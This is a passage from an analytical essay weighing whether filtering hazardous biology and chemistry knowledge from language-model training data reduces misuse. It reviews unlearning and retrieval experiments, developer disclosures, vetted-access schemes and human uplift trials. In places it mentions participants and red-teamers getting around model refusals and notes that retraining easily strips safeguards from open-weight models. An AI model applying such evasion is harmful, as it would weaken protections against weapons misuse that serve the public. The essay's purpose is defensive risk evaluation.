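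On public figures, the original model scored 57.7 from memory, and one unlearning method lowered that to 44.6, a gap of 13.1 points. When both models had tools, the original scored 74.6 and the unlearned model 68.6, a gap of 6.0 points. Search therefore put back some of what unlearning removed, but not all of it. The unlearned model with tools did score higher than the original from memory, but that isn't the right comparison, because the original can use the same tools.

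With tools, the difference also roughly halved for one of the other three unlearning methods, from 14.8 points to 7.1, but grew slightly for the other two, from 6.6 to 7.5 and from 11.9 to 13.5. Those two models did at least as well as the original on related questions about knowledge the researchers had not tried to erase, so general damage is unlikely to explain the result. In this experiment, search restored much of the missing performance in absolute terms but did not reliably close the gap with the original model.

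I would not apply these figures to pathogens. Facts about famous people are easier to find than scattered technical material, so search should be a better substitute for them. Unlearning also leaves traces that help a model recognise the right answer, and a properly filtered model would lack them. Both differences suggest a wider gap for hazardous knowledge, though stronger models, which search better than the 4-billion-parameter one in this test, might narrow it.

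### Wei and O'Brien

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, has publicly explained why the company decided not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on the model's abilities in these areas, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei acknowledges filtering's main advantage, that nobody can extract knowledge a model never had, but he thinks making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the model would be far less useful to scientists.

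Wei also expects filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. This is close to the marginal-benefit argument, except that the model finds the filtered knowledge elsewhere for the attacker. Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers, partly because a developer can update them when somebody finds a way around them.

Kyle O'Brien welcomed Wei's account but asked for the evidence behind it. Wei had not said how large the reductions were, how carefully Anthropic had filtered the data, or whether the tests covered practical work as well as textbook questions. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the discarded documents with harmless text on related subjects. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, adding extra general biology text had prevented most of the damage to benign knowledge, so an experiment without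 this step could overstate the damage that filtering has to do.

O'Brien and Wei disagree less than they seem to. O'Brien agrees that it will be hard to remove material precisely with simple filters, and Wei accepts that the balance might differ for other threats. They are also considering different products, since Anthropic can screen every conversation with its models and O'Brien is mainly concerned with open-weight ones. A filter that adds little to Anthropic's defences could still be one of the few defences an open-weight developer has.

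The published evidence, though limited, favours O'Brien on the effect of narrow filtering, because the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed much of the target knowledge with little harm to the rest. But Wei was describing what it would take to make a leading model unhelpful with weapons, which is much harder than getting it to score poorly on factual questions. The retrieval test gives some support to Wei's expectation about search, and O'Brien and colleagues themselves list retrieval among the weaknesses of filtering.

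### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and copyright risks (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

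OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, which covers its open-weight models of August 2025, reports that the company filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge with the filters it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI discloses less about GPT-6 Astra, a newer closed model. The *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the text only as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives more attention to safeguards at the time of use, including training the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as high risk.

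Moonshot is a partial exception, since it published hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without its risk-reduction measures. Developers of specialised biology models are also more specific. Maiwald and colleagues note that the makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

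Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each training run produces one fixed set of knowledge. In its more flexible alternative, training on text about a subject such as virology changes only a separate compartment of the model. The developer can later delete that compartment or keep it for trusted users. Deleting it worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models, and it acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

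### Would policing search make filtering unnecessary?

One participant in the discussion of Wei's post went further, arguing that a model that can search can still find dangerous knowledge even if the filter is perfect. The developer must therefore either train the model not to look for it or monitor what the model does. If those safeguards work, the participant reasoned, they will also stop the model from revealing what it has memorised, so the filter becomes redundant.

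This is nearly right for a model that a company runs as a service. A screen that catches a dangerous answer can catch it whether the answer came from memory or from a web page. But no screen catches everything, and a filter may still help with the attempts that get through. In the earlier made-up example, with internet access, 40% of attempts succeed using an unfiltered model and 35% using a filtered one. Over 1,000 attempts, the filter prevents 50 successes. If a screen stops 95% of those attempts, 50 get through, and the filter prevents only 2.5 successes.

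The screen reduces the filter's benefit by 95% but leaves its drawbacks unchanged. Whether preventing 2.5 successes justifies those drawbacks depends on how much harm each success would do. The true number could be lower, because people who get past a good screen are probably skilled, and the filter may hinder them less than most. It could be higher if somebody steals the weights, because the thief could run the model without the screen and it would still lack the filtered knowledge.

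The reasoning fails at its first step for open-weight models, because the developer has no conversation to monitor and the user chooses the tools. The developer can still train the model not to search. When Chen, Liu and colleagues penalised their unlearned models for seeking out the erased facts, the score with tools fell from 68.6 to 47.5. But they assumed an adversary who controls the model's instructions and tools and does not retrain it. Retraining has generally undone safeguards of this kind easily.

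Such training also hampers defenders in a way that filtering does not. The retrieval test suggests that a clinician can give a filtered model the toxicology handbook and get a useful answer. If the developer has also trained the model to avoid looking up toxins or to perform poorly on text about them, the clinician loses that fallback, as does a poisoner.

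## Do attackers and defenders have the same alternatives?

A clinician and a poisoner can both use a toxicology handbook in a public library, as premise 3 requires. But each also has options the other lacks. The clinician has colleagues and can explain the problem to anyone, while the poisoner has time and can choose the poison. Filtering may therefore hinder attackers more or less than defenders, depending on which of these differences matter most.

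### Advantages for defenders

A clinician who gets a poor answer from a filtered model can ask a senior colleague or call a poisons centre, whereas a poisoner who consults anyone creates a possible witness. Unlike a handbook, a colleague or the centre's staff can ask what the patient looks like, notice what the clinician forgot to mention and correct a wrong assumption.

Organised attackers have less trouble getting expert help, because they have colleagues of their own. The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), most of them assumed they were doing basic or defensive research. A researcher who believes this can also ask outside experts for help in good faith.

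Some written sources are also open only to people who identify themselves. For example, researchers must register to get the biology documents behind the WMDP questions. Registering is easy, but a poisoner may not want to reveal who they are. O'Brien and colleagues, who built their filter from those documents, chose not to release the text it caught.

Clinicians can also say what they want to know and why. A poisoner has to disguise the question, and the answer may then be less useful because whoever gives it doesn't know which details matter. This seems to hinder mostly amateurs, since skilled people are better at disguising their purpose. Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists evaded its regional restrictions and obscured the purpose of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The company does not assert that they intended harm. It regards openly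 stated malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, because a capable user can make each request look beneficial.

Published sources also tend to suit the people they were written for. A clinical handbook covers symptoms and treatment in detail because clinicians buy it, but it may offer little to someone who wants to make a toxin. Defenders and attackers can therefore have access to the same substitute even though it is much more useful to one of them.

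### Advantages for attackers

A poisoner can spend a month on a search that a clinician has to finish in ten minutes. If filtering adds an hour to the search, it barely hinders the poisoner, but the patient may die. Hospitals can prepare for foreseeable emergencies by writing protocols or connecting a filtered model to a handbook in advance. But they may not have prepared for a rare toxin, in which case an unfiltered model would be especially useful.

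Attackers can also choose which agent to use, while defenders must be ready for many. Suppose there are 20 possible poisons, and public sources have a 10% chance of covering each one well enough to replace the model. If those chances are independent, a poisoner has an 88% chance of finding at least one poison that the sources cover (1 − 0.9²⁰). A clinician treating a patient for one particular poison has only a 10% chance of finding that poison covered. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a physical version of this problem, in which a drone can approach an oil facility by many routes and strike many parts of it, so the defenders cannot simply block its path.

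The example exaggerates the difference. Sources that cover one poison well probably cover similar ones too, and clinicians can divide the work among specialists. If a poisoner picks the best-documented poison, hospitals are also more likely to recognise it. Still, if a filter covers only some dangerous agents, attackers may switch to the others.

Skilled and state attackers may not need a general model. A state laboratory has its own specialists and library, so it loses little when a model is filtered, but a small hospital loses a useful source of advice. Commey found that withholding a model in this situation could hurt only the defenders.

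Anthropic's five cases complicate this picture, because some of the scientists had state support and still went to considerable trouble to use Claude. They evidently valued something it gave them, but that may have been help with drafting and computation, most of which a filter would leave intact. The cases are good evidence that skilled people want general models, but much weaker evidence that they need the knowledge a filter removes.

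### Equal gaps with unequal effects

Even if the clinician and the poisoner had equally good substitutes, a filter could affect them differently, because a clinician may need one fact while an attack may need a long series of steps to succeed.

An attack might have ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. If each step has a 0.7 chance of success with the attacker's fallback and a 0.8 chance with an unfiltered model, the chance of completing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, with the fallback and 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model therefore makes the attack almost four times as likely to succeed. For a clinician with a single fact to look up, the same improvement raises the chance of success from 70% to 80%, making success only a seventh more likely.

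The filter lowers the attackers' success rate by 7.9 percentage points and the clinicians' by 10, so it would do slightly more harm than good if attacks and look-ups were equally common and equally important. It is also true that the filter prevents about three-quarters of successful attacks and only one in eight successful look-ups, but these proportions make it sound better than it is.

| Chance per step, fallback → unfiltered | Chance of completing ten steps | Ratio | Gap on the whole task |
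|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.1% → 0.6% | 6.2 | 0.5 points |
| 0.7 → 0.8 | 2.8% → 10.7% | 3.8 | 7.9 points |
| 0.8 → 0.9 | 10.7% → 34.9% | 3.2 | 24.1 points |

The ratio is largest for the least capable attackers, who nearly always fail anyway. In a ten-step task, a small gap in the success rate per step becomes a larger gap on the whole task only if each step succeeds more than about 77% of the time. A ten-step task therefore strengthens the case for filtering when attackers are fairly competent.

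However, the assumption of independence is doubtful, because a person who is careful at one step is probably careful at the next. In the extreme case, 70% of attackers can do every step and the rest can do none, and the unfiltered model raises that share to 80%. The model then increases the success rate on the ten-step task by the same amount as on the single look-up. Real attackers presumably fall between this case and full independence.

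Attackers may also be able to repeat a failed step. With three tries at each step, the chance of completing the task is 76% with the fallback and 92% with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model now makes success only about a fifth more likely, but the gap has doubled to 16 percentage points. Retries therefore undermine the claim that the model makes success four times as likely, but they make this filter more valuable. With enough retries, both chances would approach 100% and the gap would close.

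The benefit also depends on how many steps require the filtered knowledge. If the unfiltered model helps with only three of the ten steps, it raises the chance of success from 2.8% to 4.2%. Someone who also needs money, equipment and patience will gain less from a better source of facts than someone who needs only facts.

Defence also depends on a chain of steps. To contain an outbreak, health workers have to notice it, identify the cause, develop a test, find a treatment and get it to patients. If that takes ten steps with the same chances of success, the unfiltered model also makes a successful defence almost four times as likely. A long chain therefore favours filtering only where the attackers' task depends more heavily on the missing knowledge than the defenders' does.

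### Which knowledge helps which side?

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework for scientists deciding whether to publish also suits a developer deciding what a model should learn. Two variables determine how much attackers gain:

- Counterfactual possession depends on whether they could discover the knowledge themselves or hear it from other attackers.
- Absorption and application capacity is whether they would notice and understand the knowledge, and how much else they would need in order to use it. It also covers how easily knowledge meant for defence converts into knowledge useful for attack.

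The same two variables apply to defenders, along with three others: how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

More skilled attackers can do more with a piece of knowledge but are also more likely to have it already. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who could apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. By the same reasoning, a filter should hinder a science graduate more than either a complete beginner or a state laboratory.

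A language model may widen that zone, because it can explain what a beginner doesn't understand. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar effect in software security, where people with very little expertise can use ready-made attack code. Only trials with novices can show how far a model widens the zone in biology.

The defenders' variables help explain why a filter might suit one subject and not another. A software patch can reach users automatically. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Some viruses resist vaccination, which makes knowledge of how to produce them less useful for defence. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone design a better bunker. A developer who followed this reasoning would give much higher priority to filtering out methods of making a toxin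 than descriptions of the symptoms it causes.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject one version of the marginal-benefit argument. They think researchers shouldn't justify a publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that it adds little to the existing literature. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. A developer who accepted this rule could not skip filtering merely because its rivals did. It could still point to the handbook, which would be in the library even if every developer filtered.

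The table sets out Swire's four cases of disclosure, and its last column applies them to filtering.

| Swire's case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Possible example for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source | Low | High | Recognising and treating a poisoning |
| Military | High | Low | Making a toxin |
| Information Sharing | High | High | Finding flaws in software |
| Public Domain | Low | Low | A fact in every handbook |

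Filtering makes the most sense for knowledge in the Military case. It is pointless in the Public Domain case and harmful in the Open Source case. In the Information Sharing case, the developer would ideally give the knowledge only to defenders. A real document can contain all four kinds of knowledge, which is one reason filters make mistakes.

Swire also asks whether attackers can try repeatedly. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but survivors and onlookers learn where it is and tell their friends. The later model uses a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack (Shostack + Friends Blog, *Swire on Disclosure*, 2004). CITP's *Security by Obscurity* concludes that secrecy does little when an attacker can easily probe a system, and makes more sense when probing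 is difficult, impossible or pointless.

Whether trial and error can replace filtered knowledge depends on how hard it is to try again after a failure. A hacker can rerun a failed program in seconds and learn from the error message. An attempt to make a biological weapon uses up materials and time, and may attract attention. Other things being equal, filtering should therefore hinder attackers more in biology than in software. Legitimate laboratories can experiment openly, so in biology trial and error is also a better substitute for defenders than for attackers.

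### Making the alternatives unequal on purpose

A developer could also create a difference in access by releasing a filtered model to the public and a fuller one to registered users, as in the proposal mentioned earlier. It could train one model on filtered text, then continue training a copy on the text that the filter removed, which would avoid a second full training run. This method relies on filtered models being easy to retrain, which is a weakness when an attacker does the retraining.

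The other proposal, the restricted database that O'Brien and colleagues suggest, needs only one filtered model. The database should work well for single facts, given how well their filtered models used supplied text. The fuller model may be better at long tasks, since it has the background knowledge to decide what to look up. But a database is easier to divide. The developer could open the toxicology section to a poisons centre and keep the virology section closed.

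Both proposals address the critic's objection by keeping the poisoner away from the clinician's new source, but the poisoner can still use the public handbook. If the handbook already helps the poisoner nearly as much as an unfiltered model would, the filter still gives little protection. The restricted source reduces what defenders lose from filtering, so it is most valuable where public sources are poor for both sides.

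Whether special access helps also depends on the vetting. Suppose the developer admits a share v of defensive uses and, by mistake, a share u of attacks, and that everyone admitted gets the full benefit of an unfiltered model. In the earlier formula, protection falls to (1 − u) × A × the attackers' gap, and the defensive loss falls to (1 − v) × D × the defenders' gap. With A = 100, D = 40, C = 3 and both gaps at 0.1, filtering without special access has a net value of 3. If vetting admits 80% of defensive uses and 2% of attacks, the net value rises to 6. If it admits 20% of defensive uses and 10% of attacks, the net value falls to 2.8, and the developer would do better to give nobody special access.

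When the two gaps are equal, special access is worthwhile only if v × D is greater than u × A, which in this example means v must be more than two and a half times u. The cost of running the scheme would raise that threshold. The threshold would also be higher if the attackers who get through are more dangerous than average, which seems likely because passing as a defender takes some skill or standing.

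A recent case suggests that u will not be zero. Anthropic initially planned to let only a limited number of companies test its Mythos model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that they succeeded partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. A company that runs the model itself can close an account, but it has no way to recall a copied database, which would work with any model that can read it.

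Attackers can also have genuine credentials. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and he would presumably have passed any check of his qualifications. The researchers at Biopreparat could have described their work honestly and still have been helping to build weapons. Vetting should stop most untrained poisoners, but it is a poor defence against a state that can give its scientists a respectable employer and a plausible project.

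OpenAI already runs several similar programmes, although they restrict access to capable models instead of pairing a filtered model with an unfiltered one. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced in May 2026 that the company would sponsor access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, for trusted developers of biodefence tools. Selected US government and allied partners can also use it. Early participants include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, a coalition that works on vaccines against epidemics.

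Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions can use a less restricted version of the company's services. They must already have a service agreement, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. Applicants to another scheme, covered in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, must describe their organisation and intended uses.

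Such requirements probably keep u low, but they also limit v. A national laboratory has staff to complete the application and document its security, while a rural clinic may have neither the staff nor a service agreement. The clinic is also less likely to have a toxicologist on site. Vetting may therefore exclude the defenders with the widest gap.

Swire argued that secrecy suits the military because the military can reliably authenticate its own people and has a chain of command to put better defences in place. Disclosure is more useful when many outsiders need the information and there is no way to give it only to the friendly ones. Biodefence laboratories are few and well known, so their situation is fairly close to the military's. Doctors are far more numerous but have licences that a developer could check. Software defenders include almost every organisation with a computer, and by 2001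 Swire had concluded that security clearances were generally the wrong model for civilian computer security.

The idea of deliberate asymmetry is nevertheless most developed in software. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) calls it "differential access". It proposes promoting lower-risk capabilities openly and distributing medium-risk ones under controls that give certain defenders priority. In a later Lawfare article, the people who coined the term criticised both Anthropic's release to a small group of users and OpenAI's broader access tiers. In their view, neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into better defences at the organisations that most need help.

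A developer can publish the filtered model's weights, but it has to keep the fuller model on its own servers, because any registered user who had the weights could share them. Some clinics choose open-weight models because their internet connection is unreliable or they are not allowed to send patients' records to an outside company. Registration would not help those clinics, even if they easily passed the vetting.

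## What does a general model add to information that is already public?

A toxicology handbook may contain every fact a poisoner needs and still be of little help. The facts may be spread across chapters and written in technical language, and a second handbook may contradict the first. A supporter of filtering can therefore accept that the knowledge is public and still reject premise 4, the claim that public sources help an attacker about as much as an unfiltered model does. In the synthesis reply, the supporter argues that a model selects the relevant facts, combines them, puts them in plain language and adapts them to one person's question.

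Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, gave an early version of this reply and added that a model can also bring up something the user did not know to ask about. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. One suggested reason for the failure is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. When Sandbrink tried ChatGPT in June 2023, its answers readily included this distinction. Any microbiology textbook would have explained it too, so the cult's problem was hardly a lack of sources. Sandbrink acknowledged that the cult also failed for other reasons, and he left open whether the models of 2023 were better than a search engine for learning such subjects.

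The synthesis reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks a search engine is as useful as a model, but it supports filtering only if synthesis depends on the knowledge that the filter removes. A filter removes facts from a model's memory but leaves most of its ability to read, compare and explain. If the model's advantage over the handbook comes from those abilities, a poisoner who gives the handbook to a filtered model keeps most of that advantage.

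### What a search engine already does

A search engine is good at finding documents for people who know the right words. It may also find a simpler explanation if somebody has written one. The table compares an ordinary search engine with a filtered model that can search and read. Its last column is a prediction, based partly on the *Deep Ignorance* retrieval test, in which filtered models made good use of a text once they had it.

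| Function | Ordinary search engine | Filtered model with search |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right sources | Yes, if the user knows what to type | Yes, but it may lack the specialist terms |
| Combining several sources | No | Yes |
| Translating them into plain language | Only if a simpler version exists | Yes |
| Adapting them to the user's situation | No | Mostly |
| Settling contradictions and catching errors | No | Only as far as its remaining knowledge allows |
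| Raising a point the user missed | Only by luck | Only if a document or its general knowledge covers it |

A filter would probably weaken the first function and the last two the most. A model that was never trained on text about a toxin may not suggest the search term for the right paper or identify what the paper leaves out, but it should still be able to explain the paper to a beginner. We need trials with people to find out how much each function matters. The first of these compared a model plus the internet with the internet alone.

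### The early trials

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of three to play malicious actors planning a biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then scored the written plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

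The four teams without models averaged 3.52 and the eight with models averaged 3.30. Chance could easily produce a difference of 0.22 points (p = 0.64), and none of the plans was good enough to carry out. But twelve teams is a small sample, and a 95% interval calculated from the published team scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The trial made a large benefit from those models unlikely but couldn't exclude a modest one.

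Refusals also affected the result. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, and one team remarked that it "just saves time". A trial of a model that refuses detailed questions can't measure how much an open-weight model would help once somebody has removed its refusals.

RAND also ran three extra teams, all with access to language models. Two of them had little experience of biology or models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third was skilled at getting around models' safeguards and had the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score to careful reading of scientific papers rather than help from the model. Its first place is doubtful, because fewer experts marked its plan, and the plan skipped a round of discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than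 half a point on average. Still, the result suggests that capable people can do much of the synthesis themselves, which supports premise 4 for skilled attackers more than for beginners.

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that discusses the limits of these early studies, Walsh (2024) quotes RAND as concluding that language models do not add to the danger of biological attacks by people outside governments. A study of twelve teams using models from 2023 can't support such a general claim. The full report is more careful and warns that the researchers did not measure how far the models were from being useful.

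OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with more people and much shorter tasks. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Each person completed five research tasks on different stages of creating a biological threat, and most tasks took 20 to 30 minutes.

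Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although the company notes that the result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. We therefore can't tell whether the experts gained more because of their training or because they had a model that didn't refuse.

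GPT-4 could not browse the web in this trial, so whatever it added to the participants' own searches came from its memory or from processing text they gave it. The researchers also found more dangerous material online than they had expected, which supports premise 3. Because biological attacks are still rare, they suspected that a lack of laboratory access and expertise holds attackers back more than a lack of information does. 1a3orn's Blocker Principle is based on this reasoning.

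Peppin and colleagues reviewed these trials and two weaker studies, and concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet alone. They also criticised the evidence. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in three of the four studies. Anthropic had reported a "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without publishing the full method or saying whether the result was significant. All the studies concerned information and planning, which are early steps among the many that an attack requires.

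Their criticisms were fair, but they weaken reassuring conclusions as much as alarming ones. Both large trials were too small to detect a moderate effect, so their results don't rule out that the models gave some real help. The conclusion also applied to models that are now several generations old.

### A larger effect in 2026

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. The researchers came from two universities, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models. "In silico" means that the participants did all the work on a computer rather than in a laboratory.

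The trial had two cohorts of biology novices. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience worked on coding and design problems. Most of them did one task, either with or without models. The eight task sets had time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

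People in the model condition could use several leading AI models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as a Google tool that searches the web and writes research reports. People in the control condition could use the internet but had to avoid the AI summaries in search results.

Novices with models gave 4.16 times as many right answers per wrong answer as the controls did (an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% for the controls. They did better than the controls on seven of the eight task sets, though the size of the difference varied greatly.

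| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 |
| Questions on working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 |

The researchers had scores on four of the tests from experts who used the internet but no models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of these tests. On the virology problems, for example, the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so extra time may explain part of the novices' lead.

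Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a test of standard molecular biology, the models scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. The novices evidently didn't use the models as well as they could have, perhaps because they couldn't tell which answers to trust. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of very hard questions, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that exam online, so the exception may not be real.

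The study has serious limits. Ten people split the roughly 200 short questions between them, so only one or two answered each, and some participants had experience of testing language models. Participants also knew whether they had a model, since there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot, and those who expected the models to help may have tried harder when they had them.

Most participants who answered the short questions also earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and they could stop when they felt they were getting nowhere. Some of the controls may therefore have answered wrongly because they gave up, whereas a determined attacker might keep going. Even so, the lower end of the interval is an odds ratio of 2.63, and the effect appears on several very different tests. I think the trial refutes the claim that a search engine is about as good as a model for novices answering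 hard biology questions.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because language models coded the participants' free-text comments, and participants may have run into refusals without mentioning them. Still, refusals are a less likely explanation for these results than for those of RAND's trial.

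### When both groups have the right paper

The exception in the last row of the table is the most relevant to filtering. In the long virology task, the researchers gave both groups the published paper describing the underlying method. The people without models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper narrowed the difference between the groups because participants had to read for the information instead of searching for it.

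If that is right, much of a model's value on such tasks comes from finding the right source. This partly supports critics of filtering, since a poisoner who already has the right document would lose little without the model, but most attackers would have to find it first. When the researchers gave models this task without the paper, the models consistently found the relevant literature on the web. These models were unfiltered and had presumably been trained on a good deal of virology, and nobody knows whether a filtered model would have searched for the right things.

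One task with about 15 participants can't settle this. The models did not receive the paper directly, so the test doesn't show how much they could have helped somebody read it. The researchers also left part of the instructions out of the human version and marked people on seven criteria instead of ten. These differences mainly undermine the comparison of people with models working alone, since both groups of people had the same instructions.

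In written comments on what had helped most, 35% of participants with models cited explanations of concepts, 25% cited finding information, and only 12% cited spotting errors. Yet the researchers found that access to models increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points, while independent explanation barely changed. They suggest that catching errors may account for more of the improvement than explanation does.

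Spotting an error usually takes some knowledge of the subject, so it is one of the abilities a filter is most likely to weaken. The estimate is very rough, with a 95% interval from 6 to 67 points, but it suggests that making technical prose easier to read is not the main thing a model adds.

### Answers and plans

A person who answers more questions correctly won't necessarily produce a better plan. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon tested planning directly in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). They asked whether a model helps a non-expert turn "dispersed information into a coherent plan", a phrase that summarizes the synthesis reply. People with little training in the relevant science wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used a model.

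Some participants used a model from the start, while others had only an ordinary search engine. Part of the search-engine group revised their plans with the model on another day. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as good as an expert's. But the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological domain.

In the other three domains, then, good instructions did not lead to a confirmed advantage. These results support the critic's premise 4 more than the Scale AI and SecureBio trial did, perhaps because a plan depends on many things besides hard scientific questions. The two trials also used different models. In the revision test, nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could come partly from having more time to think.

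Brent and McKelvey (2025), also at RAND, questioned three models from 2024 about a procedure for producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. Their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reaches the more alarming conclusion that such models can already guide a motivated user towards biological weapons.

Brent and McKelvey's paper differs sharply in tone from RAND's report of two years earlier, but the two address different questions. Mouton and colleagues asked whether teams with models made better plans than teams without them. Brent and McKelvey asked whether the models' guidance was correct, and had no comparison group using a search engine. Their evidence makes it harder to argue that models know too little to be dangerous, but it doesn't show how much an attacker would lose if the models knew less.

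### Remembered knowledge and skill with sources

None of these trials separates the effect of knowledge a model learned in training from the effect of its ability to use sources. Filtering removes only that knowledge, so it might have eliminated most of the 12 points that models added in the Scale AI and SecureBio tests, or hardly any of them.

The scores of models working alone give some reason to expect a large loss from filtering. On the short questions, they answered from a single prompt, apparently without searching the web, and still beat many of the novices who had both models and the internet. Much of their advantage therefore seems to have come from what they learned in training, which a filter could remove. But some of it must have been reasoning skill. The molecular biology test also covers ordinary laboratory methods, most of which a narrow hazard filter would leave in the training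 data. The virology and pathogen tests are closer to what a filter would target.

A model that knows less about toxins is probably also worse at finding and judging documents about them. The loss from filtering could therefore be larger than a memory test suggests, especially when no single document contains the answer.

No published trial seems to have compared a filtered model plus the internet with an unfiltered model plus the internet, which would measure how much difference filtering makes when people can also search online. The laboratory trials in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) instead compared ordinary models plus the internet with the internet alone.

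Testing people with a filtered model that has already been released would not be enough. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model for which Reflection AI filtered the pretraining data and which it also trained to avoid giving harmful help. In the company's own conversational tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests on average.

If people did badly on a hazardous task with such a model, the cause could be refusals, missing knowledge, or both. Comparing it with another company's unfiltered model would not separate these causes, because the two models would differ in many other ways.

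To isolate the filter's effect, a trial would have to compare two versions of one model that differed only in filtering, and give all participants internet access. Half of the participants using each version would also receive the key documents. If participants with the filtered version did worse only when they had to find the documents themselves, the filtered knowledge would matter mainly for search. If they did worse even when given the documents, it would also matter for understanding them.

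Such a trial could avoid dangerous material by using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, as researchers have already done. Finding a suitable pair of models would be harder. The matched pairs from *Deep Ignorance* are public, but they are small and probably too weak to help anybody much with a 13-hour task.

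## Can a model supply the practical skill that documents leave out?

A poisoner with an accurate plan can still ruin a batch by contaminating it, misreading an instrument or missing an early mistake. People usually learn to avoid such errors by practising beside somebody experienced. A handbook can't replace that person, but a model can answer questions during a task and comment on a photograph of the result. If that is enough to coach a beginner, public documents are a worse substitute for a model than trials that assess answers and plans suggest.

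### Kinds of tacit knowledge

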